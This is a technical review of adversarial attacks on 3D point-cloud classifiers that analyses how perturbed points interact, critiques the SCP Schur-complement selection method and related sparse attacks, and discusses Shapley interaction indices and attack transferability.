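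When an attack raises channel maxima, max pooling makes the points' effects redundant, rather than synergistic as in deletion. Suppose a channel's maximum is 5.0 and two added points have values of 6.0 and 5.8. Separately, they would raise the maximum by 1.0 and 0.8, but together they raise it by only 1.0, so the interaction is 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. Arya and colleagues saw the consequence of this during optimisation. When two added points came too close, one overshadowed the other's contribution, and the points tended to drift apart on the way to a good solution.

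Their optimiser begins with copies of the points that have the largest gradients. It moves them in steps that start large and gradually shrink, and pulls back any that move too far from the surface. A copy with no gradient takes a step in a random direction, so it may still reach a useful position. Large early steps let the points leave poor positions where smaller steps would have kept them. With 100 points and the tighter distance limit, shrinking steps reached 77.6% success against PointNet, compared with 67.0% for steps of constant size.

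### A penalty on blocks of space

*Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a different penalty, which treats nearby points as a group. The method slides a small block through the space around the shape and groups the changes that fall inside it. The penalty for each block is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, so two points that each move a distance d add 1.41d if they are in the same block and 2d if they are in different blocks. The penalty can also reduce all the changes in a block to exactly zero. To solve the combined problem, the method gives each term its own copy of the changes, optimises the copies separately and repeatedly pulls them back together.

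Across eight classifiers, the attack changed an average of 3.7% to 4.7% of the points. For PointNet it changed 4.4%, or about 90 of 2,048 points, compared with 7.6% for the attack without a penalty on the number of points changed. An otherwise identical version with a different solver needed 4.8%, so a better optimiser accounts for part of the reduction. Shi and colleagues did not compare their attack directly with that of Kim and colleagues, whose code was not public.

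The discount for sharing a block is fixed before the attack begins, regardless of whether the points have synergy. It helps if neighbouring points have synergy and wastes changes if they are redundant, as Arya and colleagues found the added points to be. The smaller totals don't show which happened, because the block penalty also discourages movement in general.

### Trying every combination of parts

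An attacker can find a good set of points without relying on a gradient by dividing the shape into a few parts and trying every combination. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call this SubAttack in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*. It divides the shape into up to four equal parts by hashing each point's coordinates, which effectively assigns the points at random. It runs the classifier on each part alone and keeps the parts that the classifier still recognises. Then it attacks every non-empty combination of these parts and selects the altered shape closest to the original, as measured by a weighted sum of three distances.

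Four parts give 15 combinations: four single parts, six pairs, four triples and the complete set. K parts give 2ᴷ − 1 combinations, which is 255 for eight parts and more than a million for 20. A revised version of SubAttack chooses a combination at every step. It scores each combination by how much it lowers a margin-based loss, minus a weighted distortion, and moves only the points in the best one.

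Chen and colleagues also ran their attack without the division into parts, which shows how much the combinations add. Both versions succeeded on every shape. Chamfer distances are again in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Classifier | Chamfer, whole shape | Chamfer, combinations | Seconds, whole shape | Seconds, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 8.69 |
| PointNet++ | 0.37 | 0.33 | 8.79 | 68.09 |
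| DGCNN | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 3.10 |
| CurveNet | 0.79 | 0.69 | 10.10 | 57.52 |

Trying combinations reduced the Chamfer distance by 5% to 13% and took 5 to 13 times as long. A per-point score produced a much larger improvement. The whole-shape version makes each point's step proportional to the size of its gradient, recomputes the gradients at every step, and searches for the smallest overall step size that works. Its Chamfer distance on PointNet was 0.43, compared with 2.36 for an earlier attack that moves all points by the same step. Most of the improvement evidently came from recomputing the gradients and choosing the step size well.

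The parts are also too large to isolate cooperating points. Each of the four parts contains 256 of the 1,024 points, so even the smallest combination may move seven times as many points as the joint attack of Kim and colleagues, though many of them barely move. The interaction between two parts is the sum of 65,536 pairwise interactions between points, plus all the higher-order terms that involve both parts. Strong synergy in one pair can be lost in this sum, or redundancy elsewhere can cancel it. About a quarter of the time, both points of a cooperating pair fall into the same part, and their interaction is counted in that part's individual effect.

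### Measuring contributions after the attack

The 15 scores contain more information about whole parts than SubAttack uses. The set effect formula for four parts has exactly 15 coefficients, so all the interactions between parts could be calculated from the fall in loss for every combination, if each part's movement were held fixed. The final distances in the original version can't be used for this, because the attack optimises each combination separately and may move the same part differently each time.

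Joint optimisation produces only a set of moved points and their displacements, which doesn't show whether the points' effects reinforced each other or simply added up. An attacker could check by applying the final displacements to each of 36 points alone and then to each of the 630 pairs, which takes only 666 forward passes.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud*, used a simpler measure of each point's contribution. After an attack that moved the whole shape, they returned each point to its original place and recorded how much the classifier's confidence recovered. On a scale where the largest displacement is 1, over 46% of the points had moved between 0.1 and 0.3. These points used about a third of the distance budget but accounted for only 14% of the measured contribution. Points that had moved more than 0.6 accounted for about 3%.

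Sun and colleagues concluded that many points use up the budget without helping much. Their attack therefore first selects points with large gradients, along with their neighbours, and optimises only those. It moves a point back towards its original place if its gradient becomes small. The attack succeeded on 97% to 99.7% of shapes, depending on the classifier, so choosing points before optimising them can also work.

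However, returning one point at a time can make a redundant point look useless. If an attacker has moved A, B, C and D, returning only A or only B changes nothing because the other still has the same effect, but returning both would raise the margin by 3. C and D would each get a contribution of 5, because returning either one removes their synergy as well as its own effect. Some of the points that seemed to waste the budget may therefore have been duplicates of each other, and returning all of them at once could make the attack fail.

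## Choosing points of a 3D shape with a second-derivative test

SCP (sparse and cooperative perturbation) uses second derivatives at the original shape to choose a set of points before moving any of them. In joint optimisation, by contrast, interactions affect the choice of points only once the shape has begun to change. Tang and colleagues posted SCP in December 2025 and presented it at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2026. They argue that earlier sparse attacks treat each point's contribution as independent, although point cloud networks combine neighbouring points in ways that make them interact. Two points in an important region might together activate or suppress a feature that neither could change much alone. An attacker who could find such points should need fewer points and could move them less.

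### A definition based on averages

Suppose the attacker has a movement δᵢ in mind for each of t points. Let L be the misclassification loss, and let the weights αᵢ be positive numbers that sum to 1. Tang and colleagues call the movements cooperative if

L(α₁δ₁ + … + αₜδₜ) > α₁L(δ₁) + … + αₜL(δₜ).

The left side is the loss when all the points move at once, each by a fraction αᵢ of its full movement. The right side is the weighted average of the losses when each point makes its full movement alone. For two points with equal weights, the definition compares the loss when both move halfway at once to the average of the losses when each moves all the way alone.

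Tang and colleagues then state that the inequality holds wherever the loss is strictly convex in the joint movement, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. The loss is strictly convex if the Hessian block for the chosen points is positive definite, so that δᵀHδ is above zero for every nonzero movement δ of those points. SCP therefore searches for a set of points whose Hessian block is positive definite.

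### From 1,024 points to about 34

SCP starts with an ordinary per-point score, the length of the loss gradient at each of the 1,024 points, and keeps the 256 points with the longest gradients. The Hessian block for these points has 768 rows, and testing every subset of these points is infeasible, so SCP builds the set one point at a time.

Let A be the Hessian block of the points selected so far, C the candidate's own 3 × 3 block, and B the block that couples the candidate to the selected points. If A is positive definite, the enlarged block is positive definite exactly when the matrix

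C − BᵀA⁻¹B

is too. This matrix is the Schur complement. To see what it measures, move the candidate by v and let the selected points move by u to wherever the second-order part of the loss is lowest. That happens at u = −A⁻¹Bv, and the second-order part is then ½vᵀ(C − BᵀA⁻¹B)v. The Schur complement is therefore the curvature that remains for the candidate after the other points have adjusted to it. Tang and colleagues call its smallest eigenvalue the Schur surplus and add the candidate if the surplus is positive.

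They also relax the test slightly, adding any candidate with a surplus above −10⁻⁶. This allows for rounding errors and lets in borderline points. However, once a point with a negative surplus joins the set, A is no longer positive definite, so the rule behind the test no longer strictly applies to later candidates.

Once the set of points is fixed, SCP optimises all their movements together, minimising the misclassification loss plus a penalty on distortion. The procedure comes from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* and uses ten rounds of binary search and 500 gradient steps. Because the optimisation is joint, interactions between points affect the movements at this stage, whether or not the selection found any synergy.

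### Results against other sparse attacks

Tang and colleagues attacked PointNet, DGCNN and two newer classifiers, PTv1 and Mamba3D. PTv1, the first Point Transformer, computes weights for how much each point draws on its neighbours. Mamba3D processes the points as a sequence. The table shows the attack's success rate on ModelNet40 in percent, with the number of changed points in brackets.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PTv1 | Mamba3D |
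|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding sticks of points | 83.7 (210) | 73.7 (500) | 61.6 (500) | 74.9 (500) |
| Random removal | 53.2 (413) | 40.2 (689) | 42.8 (427) | 50.6 (482) |
| Critical-point removal | 21.7 (50) | 8.9 (86) | 12.8 (114) | 7.5 (97) |
| High-saliency removal | 60.5 (200) | 46.2 (200) | 37.3 (200) | 51.1 (200) |
| Low-saliency removal | 57.8 (200) | 43.1 (200) | 32.1 (200) | 48.7 (200) |
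| Kim and colleagues | 89.4 (36) | 73.6 (138) | 54.7 (207) | 73.3 (74) |
| SCP | 100 (34) | 100 (62) | 100 (52) | 100 (49) |

These are the results for the real scans of ScanObjectNN:

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PTv1 | Mamba3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding sticks of points | 87.5 (210) | 85.9 (500) | 74.7 (500) | 88.2 (500) |
| Random removal | 60.2 (397) | 44.9 (712) | 61.1 (488) | 65.2 (473) |
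| Critical-point removal | 43.8 (70) | 28.6 (93) | 25.6 (125) | 22.5 (106) |
| High-saliency removal | 67.1 (200) | 38.0 (200) | 31.6 (200) | 53.1 (200) |
| Low-saliency removal | 65.0 (200) | 33.9 (200) | 27.7 (200) | 49.4 (200) |
| Kim and colleagues | 91.7 (34) | 78.3 (110) | 49.2 (206) | 72.5 (52) |
| SCP | 100 (32) | 100 (60) | 100 (53) | 100 (51) |

SCP fooled every classifier on every shape. It needed slightly fewer points than joint optimisation on PointNet, where joint optimisation needed only 36, and far fewer on DGCNN and PTv1.

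The attacks ran under unequal conditions. Tang and colleagues configured SCP for its highest possible success rate but used the settings from the original papers for the sparse baselines. Their PointNet figures for Kim and colleagues' attack are identical to the published ones, so they evidently copied the figures instead of rerunning the attack. That attack used 250 optimisation steps. If each of SCP's ten rounds runs for 500 steps, SCP uses 5,000, or 20 times as many. A longer search might have succeeded on some of the shapes where the older attack failed.

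The comparison of distances is also uncertain. On PointNet and ModelNet40, SCP has a Chamfer distance of 0.74 × 10⁻⁴ and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0032, compared with 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.0188 for Kim and colleagues. But SCP's total movement is only plausible if its distances are squared, and Kim and colleagues write their formulas with unsquared distances. If they also computed their results with unsquared distances, SCP's farthest point moved about 0.056, roughly three times as far as theirs. In Tang and colleagues' results, random removal and both saliency attacks have smaller Hausdorff distances than SCP on all four classifiers and both datasets, although the paper's text states that the sparse baselines have larger ones.

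### Results against dense attacks

A dense attack may move every point. Tang and colleagues set five dense attacks to reach 100% success and then compared their distortion. PGD and IFGM repeatedly follow the gradient, GeoA³ is designed to preserve the surface's curvature, AOF works on the shape's frequency components, and SI-Adv restricts the direction in which each point moves. The table gives the Chamfer distances on ModelNet40 in units of 10⁻⁴.

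| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PTv1 | Mamba3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.6 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 28.4 |
| IFGM | 9.0 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| GeoA³ | 4.9 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| AOF | 18.1 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| SI-Adv | 2.9 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| SCP | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

SCP has the lowest Chamfer distance for every classifier on both datasets. It changes an average of 49 points across the eight tests, about one-twentieth of the points in the shape.

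A Chamfer distance averages over all the points, and most of SCP's points don't move. SCP's advantage is smaller on other measures. The l₂ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared movements, was 1.38 for SCP and 1.35 for SI-Adv on DGCNN, and 1.01 for SCP and 0.85 for IFGM on Mamba3D. AOF also had a smaller Hausdorff distance than SCP against three of the four classifiers on ScanObjectNN. In those cases the sparse attack concentrated its distortion in fewer points but didn't reduce it on every measure.

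### How far two points must move

Tang and colleagues then limited the size of the set for PointNet. Hausdorff distances are in units of 10⁻².

| Points | ModelNet40 success (%) | Hausdorff | l₂ norm | ScanObjectNN success (%) | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8 | 6.06 | 0.45 | 89.3 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 2.68 | 0.44 | 96.8 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 98.7 | 1.92 | 0.44 | 99.4 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 99.2 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 99.96 | 0.60 |
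| About 30 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.42 |

Moving two points is nearly always enough for the attack to succeed, but they have to move much farther. On ModelNet40, the farthest-moved point shifts by about 0.25 in a set of two and about 0.056 in the full set, measured as the square root of the Hausdorff distance.

These figures allow a rough check for synergy. If all the points had the same slope and their effects added up, an attack with 34 points would need to move each point only one-seventeenth as far as an attack with two, and the l₂ norm would fall by a factor of about four. In fact, the farthest movement fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its two-point value, and the l₂ norm rose slightly.

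The later points therefore contributed less than the first two. They may have had smaller gradients or been redundant, or the full sets may have needed larger movements for shapes where moving two points couldn't fool the model. Strong synergy would have reduced the movements by more than the additive prediction, but the averages don't show this.

For a physical test, Tang and colleagues restricted the selection to points close to each other. They 3D-printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to a printed object, and scanned the object again. PointNet classified the objects correctly without the patches and wrongly with them. Tang and colleagues show examples but don't give a success rate.

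### The inequality and the convexity test disagree

SCP's success rates show that the attack works, but not that its selected points reinforce each other. That claim rests on inferring synergy from positive definiteness, and the inference has several gaps. The objections below are this report's own, and most can be checked by hand.

By Jensen's inequality, a strictly convex function's value at the average of several inputs is lower than the average of its values at those inputs. For example, x² is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2, which average to 2, but it is only 1 at the midpoint, x = 1. SCP's definition of cooperation reverses this inequality. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, a positive definite Hessian therefore guarantees the opposite of cooperation, and a negative definite one would guarantee cooperation.

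How much this matters depends on whether the attacker wants L to rise or fall. Tang and colleagues minimise L, with the negative cross-entropy as an example, so a lower L means a more effective attack. Convexity then helps the attacker, because making half of each movement together does better than the average full movement. But the printed definition then describes movements that do worse together. If the attacker instead wanted L to rise, the definition would describe a benefit from moving the points together, but convexity would rule out that benefit.

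The simplest fix is to keep the minimised loss and reverse the inequality. The convexity test then matches the definition, but it still doesn't detect synergy.

### An average is not a sum

Synergy compares the joint effect of moving several points with the sum of their separate effects, whereas SCP's definition compares the effect of moving several points partway with the average effect of moving each one fully. The two can disagree. Suppose that moving either of two points a distance x lowers the loss by √x, and that the effects add up exactly, so the interaction is zero. Moving both points by a half lowers the loss by 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while moving either one by 1 lowers it by only 1. The repaired inequality counts this pair as cooperative because each point has diminishing returns, so splitting a given amount of movement between them lowers the loss more.

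A small Hessian shows what the Schur test does with interactions. Let each of two points move along a single line, by x₁ and x₂, and let the Hessian be [[1, b], [b, 1]]. The second-order change in the loss is

½x₁² + ½x₂² + bx₁x₂.

The interaction is the last term, b times the product of the movements. With A = 1, B = b and C = 1, the Schur surplus is 1 − b². The table shows the results for movements of 1.

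| b | Either point alone | Both points | Interaction | Half of each | Schur surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 0.75 | −3.00 |

The pairs with b = 0.5 and b = −0.5 have opposite interactions, so one is synergistic and the other redundant whether the attacker wants the loss to rise or fall. Both pass with the same surplus, and the pair with no interaction has the largest surplus. The pair with the strongest interaction fails, although it is the only one that satisfies the printed definition, since 0.75 is more than the average of 0.5.

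The same holds for larger sets. When A is positive definite, BᵀA⁻¹B has no negative eigenvalues, so coupling of either sign can only reduce the Schur surplus. Strong synergy and strong redundancy therefore both make a candidate more likely to fail.

A masked pair is the extreme case. If neither point has curvature of its own, the Hessian is [[0, b], [b, 0]]. Its eigenvalues, b and −b, can't both be positive, so the matrix is never positive definite. A point with no effect alone also usually has a gradient close to zero, so it is unlikely to make the shortlist of 256 candidates. SCP is therefore poorly suited to finding the sets that top-k selection and greedy re-scoring also miss.

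The Hessian alone also can't determine whether two points cooperate, because that depends on the directions in which they move. With b = 0.5, moving both points forwards gives an interaction of +0.5, but moving one forwards and the other backwards gives −0.5. SCP chooses its points before setting their directions. SubAttack, by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by scoring actual movements, but only for large parts of the shape.

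### What the second derivatives contain

The Hessian may also contain little information about how a network combines its points. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. *SmoothHess* (2023) explains that such networks are piecewise linear, so their outputs have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. PointNet without its alignment step is one such network. Each logit is a linear function of the coordinates until a ReLU unit switches on or off, or a different point supplies a channel's maximum.

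In the earlier max-pooling example, the deletions of P and Q had strong synergy in one channel. While P holds the maximum in that channel, a small movement of Q doesn't affect the channel's value, so every second derivative involving Q is zero there. The synergy appears only after a change large enough for Q to become the maximum. A Hessian test at the original shape therefore can't detect synergy from max pooling, which is the best-understood source of synergy in PointNet.

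SCP uses the ordinary Hessian, but *SmoothHess* avoids this problem for pairwise interactions by averaging the network over random changes to its input, which rounds off the corners. The averaged network's Hessian is not zero, and Stein's lemma allows it to be estimated from gradients alone. The random changes can be about as large as the intended movements, so the estimate can include nearby corners.

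If L is a cross-entropy, its Hessian does contain curvature, but the curvature comes from the step that converts logits into probabilities. With two categories and a piecewise-linear network, the interaction between points i and j is

p(1 − p)mᵢmⱼ,

where p is the probability of the correct category, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the changes in the margin when each point moves alone. Any two movements that lower the margin therefore have synergy on the cross-entropy scale, even though their effects on the margin simply add up. The strongest interactions are also between the points with the largest single effects, which a per-point ranking would select anyway.

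Something similar can happen with more categories. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved that when a piecewise-linear network has many categories and is very confident, the Hessian has approximately one direction of curvature, parallel to the gradient. They also compared importance scores with and without the Hessian on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The scores were similar when the classifier was confident and differed when it was not. ModelNet40 has only 40 categories, so the approximation may be less accurate there.

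Singla and colleagues also proved that in piecewise-linear networks the Hessian of the cross-entropy never has a negative eigenvalue. This makes the result of SCP's test depend heavily on the choice of loss:

| Loss used in the test | Curvature in a piecewise-linear network | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Never negative | At most 13 points can pass the strict test, but all pass with the tolerance |
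| Negative cross-entropy | Never positive | No point passes the strict test |
| Margin | Zero almost everywhere | No point passes the strict test |

The limit is 13 points because the Hessian's rank is at most the number of categories, and each point needs three independent directions of curvature. With 40 categories, 13 points need 39 directions and 14 would need 42. SCP's average set of 34 points would need 102.

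These results don't carry over exactly to the networks in the experiments. The alignment step in the full PointNet adds curvature, and PTv1 and Mamba3D use smooth functions, so some points may pass the strict test. Tang and colleagues don't report how many points passed only because of the tolerance, so it is unclear how much of the selection depends on the curvature test.

A more direct test would fix a small movement δᵢ for each candidate, such as a step along its gradient, and calculate δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for each pair. The sign of the result would distinguish synergy from redundancy. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, as Singla and colleagues note, so 256 such products would cover all 32,640 pairs in SCP's shortlist. In piecewise-linear networks, this test would still miss the effects of max pooling unless it used a smoothed Hessian or measured the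 effects of the larger movements directly.

### Pairwise counts and the full Hessian

Tang and colleagues also looked for cooperation directly. For each point that SCP moved on PointNet and ModelNet40, they counted the other points that satisfied their inequality with it and those that satisfied the reverse, which they call counteractive. Most of the cooperative counts were small, but a few points cooperated with dozens of others or even more than a hundred. The counteractive counts were very low.

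If L is the negative cross-entropy, these labels are reversed, because a higher L is worse for the attacker. The counts also fit poorly with the theory behind SCP. If the loss were strictly convex in the movements of two selected points, the pair would be counteractive. A large surplus of cooperative pairs within the selected sets would therefore suggest that the loss is not convex over movements of that size. But the counts may be weak evidence about those sets. Each point in a set of 34 has only 33 possible partners within it, so counts above a hundred must include points outside the set. The counts are also not compared with those for randomly chosen points, which would show whether the selected points were unusual.

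In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the greedy search with one that analyses the complete Hessian. On ModelNet40, the results were almost identical:

| Classifier | Points, full Hessian | Points, greedy | Seconds, full Hessian | Seconds, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 | 34 | 87.9 | 11.7 |
| DGCNN | 63 | 62 | 198.0 | 24.3 |
| PTv1 | 52 | 52 | 349.2 | 43.5 |
| Mamba3D | 49 | 49 | 285.3 | 37.1 |

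Both versions succeeded on every shape, with Chamfer distances within about 1.5% of each other, and the greedy version was roughly eight times as fast. This is good evidence that the greedy search loses little compared with the slower one. But both versions look for positive definite blocks, so the comparison can't show whether positive definiteness is a good criterion for choosing points.

### The missing comparison

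Tang and colleagues don't report an experiment that changes only the selection rule, such as one that takes the same number of points with the longest gradients and optimises their movements in the same way. SCP's advantage over earlier attacks could therefore come from the Schur test, the gradient shortlist, the longer optimisation or some combination of these.

Tan and Kotthaus ran this type of comparison for their one-point attack on PointNet. With the same optimiser, the attack succeeded on 82.5% of shapes when they chose the point by its plain gradient and on 98.7% when they averaged gradients along a path. The points moved about equally far in both cases, so the difference came from the selection.

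A second attack in the same work added points in order of their averaged-gradient scores until the classifier made a mistake. It succeeded on every ModelNet40 shape, with an average of two points for PointNet, so a 100% success rate with very few points doesn't require a selection rule that accounts for interactions. But the movements were much larger, at about 0.8, compared with 0.25 for SCP's sets of two. SCP's movements may be shorter because it selects points better, but the optimisers also differed, since Tan and Kotthaus left the distance penalty out of this attack.

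*RDPA* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) selects points without using the classifier. It scores each point by how its 30 nearest neighbours are spread out in space, and uses a trained network to move the 36 highest-scoring points. The attack fooled PointNet on 93.5% of ModelNet40 shapes, compared with 89.4% for the paper's own run of Kim and colleagues' attack with 38 points. Here too, selection by a purely per-point score succeeded more often than joint optimisation, but it moved the points farther, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.095 instead of 0.020.

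A fair test of SCP would compare four sets of equal size from its shortlist of 256 points: the set that SCP chooses, the points with the largest gradients, a random set, and points that failed the Schur test. Each set would get the same optimiser, number of steps and limit on distortion. If the points that failed the test worked as well as those that passed, the shortlist and the optimisation would account for SCP's results. If SCP's set did better, applying its final movements one at a time would show whether the improvement came from synergy or from larger individual effects.

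## Measuring interactions with the Shapley interaction index

After an attack succeeds, an analyst can measure whether its changes reinforce each other by undoing some of them and rerunning the classifier. The pairwise interaction bᵢⱼ measures how two changes interact when everything else is in its original state. But in an attack that changes 30 points, two changes that reinforce each other on their own may be redundant once the other 28 points have changed. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in game theory in 1999, averages the pair's interaction over all subsets of the other 28 changes.

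### The Shapley value and the index

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's reward among its members. For an attack, the members are perturbation units, each consisting of one point or a group of points, and the reward is the set effect F(S) when only the units in S change. Suppose the n units change one after another in a random order. The Shapley value of unit i is the average effect it adds when its turn comes:

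φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the weight is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i. The Shapley values add up to the effect of changing all n units.

For two units i and j, the interaction when the units in S have already changed is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = F(S ∪ {i, j}) − F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S ∪ {j}) + F(S).

When S is empty, Δᵢⱼ(S) equals bᵢⱼ. The Shapley interaction index Iᵢⱼ is an average of Δᵢⱼ(S) that gives equal weight to every size of S from 0 to n − 2 and, within each size, equal weight to every set. Iᵢⱼ also equals the Shapley value of i when j has always changed minus the Shapley value of i when j never changes.

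Three units are enough to work through an example. Suppose units 1 and 2 each lower the margin by 1 alone, unit 3 lowers it by 3, any pair lowers it by 5, and all three lower it by 6. There are six possible orders:

| Order of changes | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Unit 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
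| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Each pair has only two contexts, so its index is the average of two numbers:

| Pair | Third unit unchanged | Third unit changed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 − 1 − 1 = +3 | 6 − 5 − 5 + 3 = −1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 − 1 − 3 = +1 | 6 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −3 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 − 1 − 3 = +1 | 6 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −3 | −1 |

Units 1 and 3 have a synergy of +1 when only they change, but their Shapley interaction index is negative because it also averages in the case where unit 2 has already changed, which makes them redundant. For an attacker who may change only two units, the relevant value is the +1.

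### Using Shapley values to choose points

A Shapley value is a per-point score that includes half of each pairwise interaction. In the earlier four-point example, A and B get 1.5 each and C and D get 3 each, so top-k selection with Shapley values picks the best pair, C and D. This method can still fail when points are duplicates. If two duplicates have an effect of 6, whether one or both are selected, and a third point independently adds 2, the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2. Top-k selection then picks both duplicates, for an effect of 6, although one duplicate and the third point would give 8.

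Liu, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality*, divide a shape into regions, rank the regions by Shapley value and perturb the highest-ranked ones. These values measure how much each region of the original shape contributes to the network's output, not how much moving the region helps the attack.

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) combines Shapley values with interactions to find groups of pixels that explain a classifier's decision, and reduces the computation from exponential to quadratic. According to *H-Sets* (2026), one version of the method reveals pixels one at a time, always adding the pixel that gives the highest confidence together with those already visible. This procedure is greedy re-scoring, so it can miss a masked pair.

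### Orders and sampling

The index can also be split by the number of other units that have changed. The interaction of order m, Iᵢⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾, averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over sets S of m other units, and the index is the average of the n − 1 orders. In the set effect formula, "order" instead counts the points in a term. In the example, units 1 and 2 have an interaction of +3 at order 0 and −1 at order 1. The coefficient of the triple is −4, which equals the order 1 interaction minus the order 0 interaction.

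Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* that the total effect is a weighted sum of the single effects and the interactions of all orders. The breakdown by order therefore shows how many other changes a pair's cooperation depends on.

Computing the index exactly is rarely possible. With 256 units, a single pair has 2²⁵⁴ contexts. An analyst can instead estimate the index by drawing a random size and a random set S of that size, running the classifier on the four combinations in Δᵢⱼ(S), and averaging Δᵢⱼ(S) over many draws. With 1,000 draws, this takes 4,000 forward passes for one pair and about 130 million for all 32,640 pairs.

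The average over all pairs is much cheaper. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, prove that a unit's interactions with all the other units add up to

[F(all) − F(all except i)] − F({i}),

which is the effect the unit adds when it changes last minus its effect when it changes first. Dividing by n − 1 and averaging over the units gives the mean index. For 256 units, this takes 514 forward passes. But synergy in some pairs can cancel redundancy in others. The mean in the three-unit example is −1/3, although one of the pairs has an index of +1.

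### Interactions and transfer to other models

An attack transfers if changes made to fool one model, the source, also fool another, the target. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong synergy within a perturbation is a sign of overfitting to the source. They studied dense attacks, which may change every pixel slightly, on ImageNet photographs. They used the fall in the margin as F and measured interactions between the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, each containing 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

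Many small steps along the gradient produce larger interactions than one large step of the same total length. After a step of size α, the gradient g becomes approximately g + αHg, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so later steps increasingly favour directions in which the loss curves upwards. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of this effect. For a total step length β and a direction with curvature λ, infinitely many small steps multiply the gradient's component in that direction by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ, while one large step multiplies it by β. With β = 1 and λ = 2, the factors are 3.2 and 1. To second order, the interactions come from the same Hessian, so they also grow when the steps favour these directions. Measurements on ResNet-32 and DenseNet-121 confirmed that interactions are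 larger after many steps when the perturbations are of equal size.

Multi-step attacks tend to transfer worse than single-step attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The basic multi-step attack fooled them on 99.6% and 36.5%, respectively. However, another multi-step attack in the same comparison, reverse adversarial perturbation, reached 99.9% on ResNet-50 and 87.8% on VGG-16, so an attack can work well on both.

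To test the link more directly, the 2020 study varied an attack's settings while keeping the perturbation the same size. For every pair of networks, perturbations with stronger average interactions on the source network transferred less well. The study also measured interactions for two attacks designed to transfer. The skip gradient method (SGM) takes more of the gradient from the shortcuts that bypass a network's layers, and the variance-reduced attack (VR) averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The table shows the interactions alongside the rates at which the same attacks fooled Inception-v3.

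| Source | Interaction: PGD | SGM | VR | Transfer (%): PGD | SGM | VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 29.4 | 65.3 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 26.0 | 64.0 | 68.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 35.5 | 64.6 | 74.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 44.4 | 72.0 | 77.6 |

If these interactions were averages per pair, the total synergy would be thousands of logit units, so they probably omit the division by n − 1. For three of the four sources, the attack with the weaker interactions always transfers better, and ResNet-152 is a partial exception. The pattern is less consistent across sources. PGD on ResNet-34 and SGM on DenseNet-121 have almost the same interaction, but their transfer rates are 29.4% and 64.6%.

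### Penalising interactions

Wang and colleagues then subtracted the average interaction from the attack's objective. In the 2022 follow-up, which repeated the experiments with error bars, this penalty raised the transfer rate from 36.5% to 63.7% for attacks built on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4, and from 63.5% to 88.5% for attacks built on ResNet-34 and tested on DenseNet-201. The penalty also raised the rate from 9.8% to 26.5% for attacks built on ResNet-34 and tested on a network trained to resist attacks.

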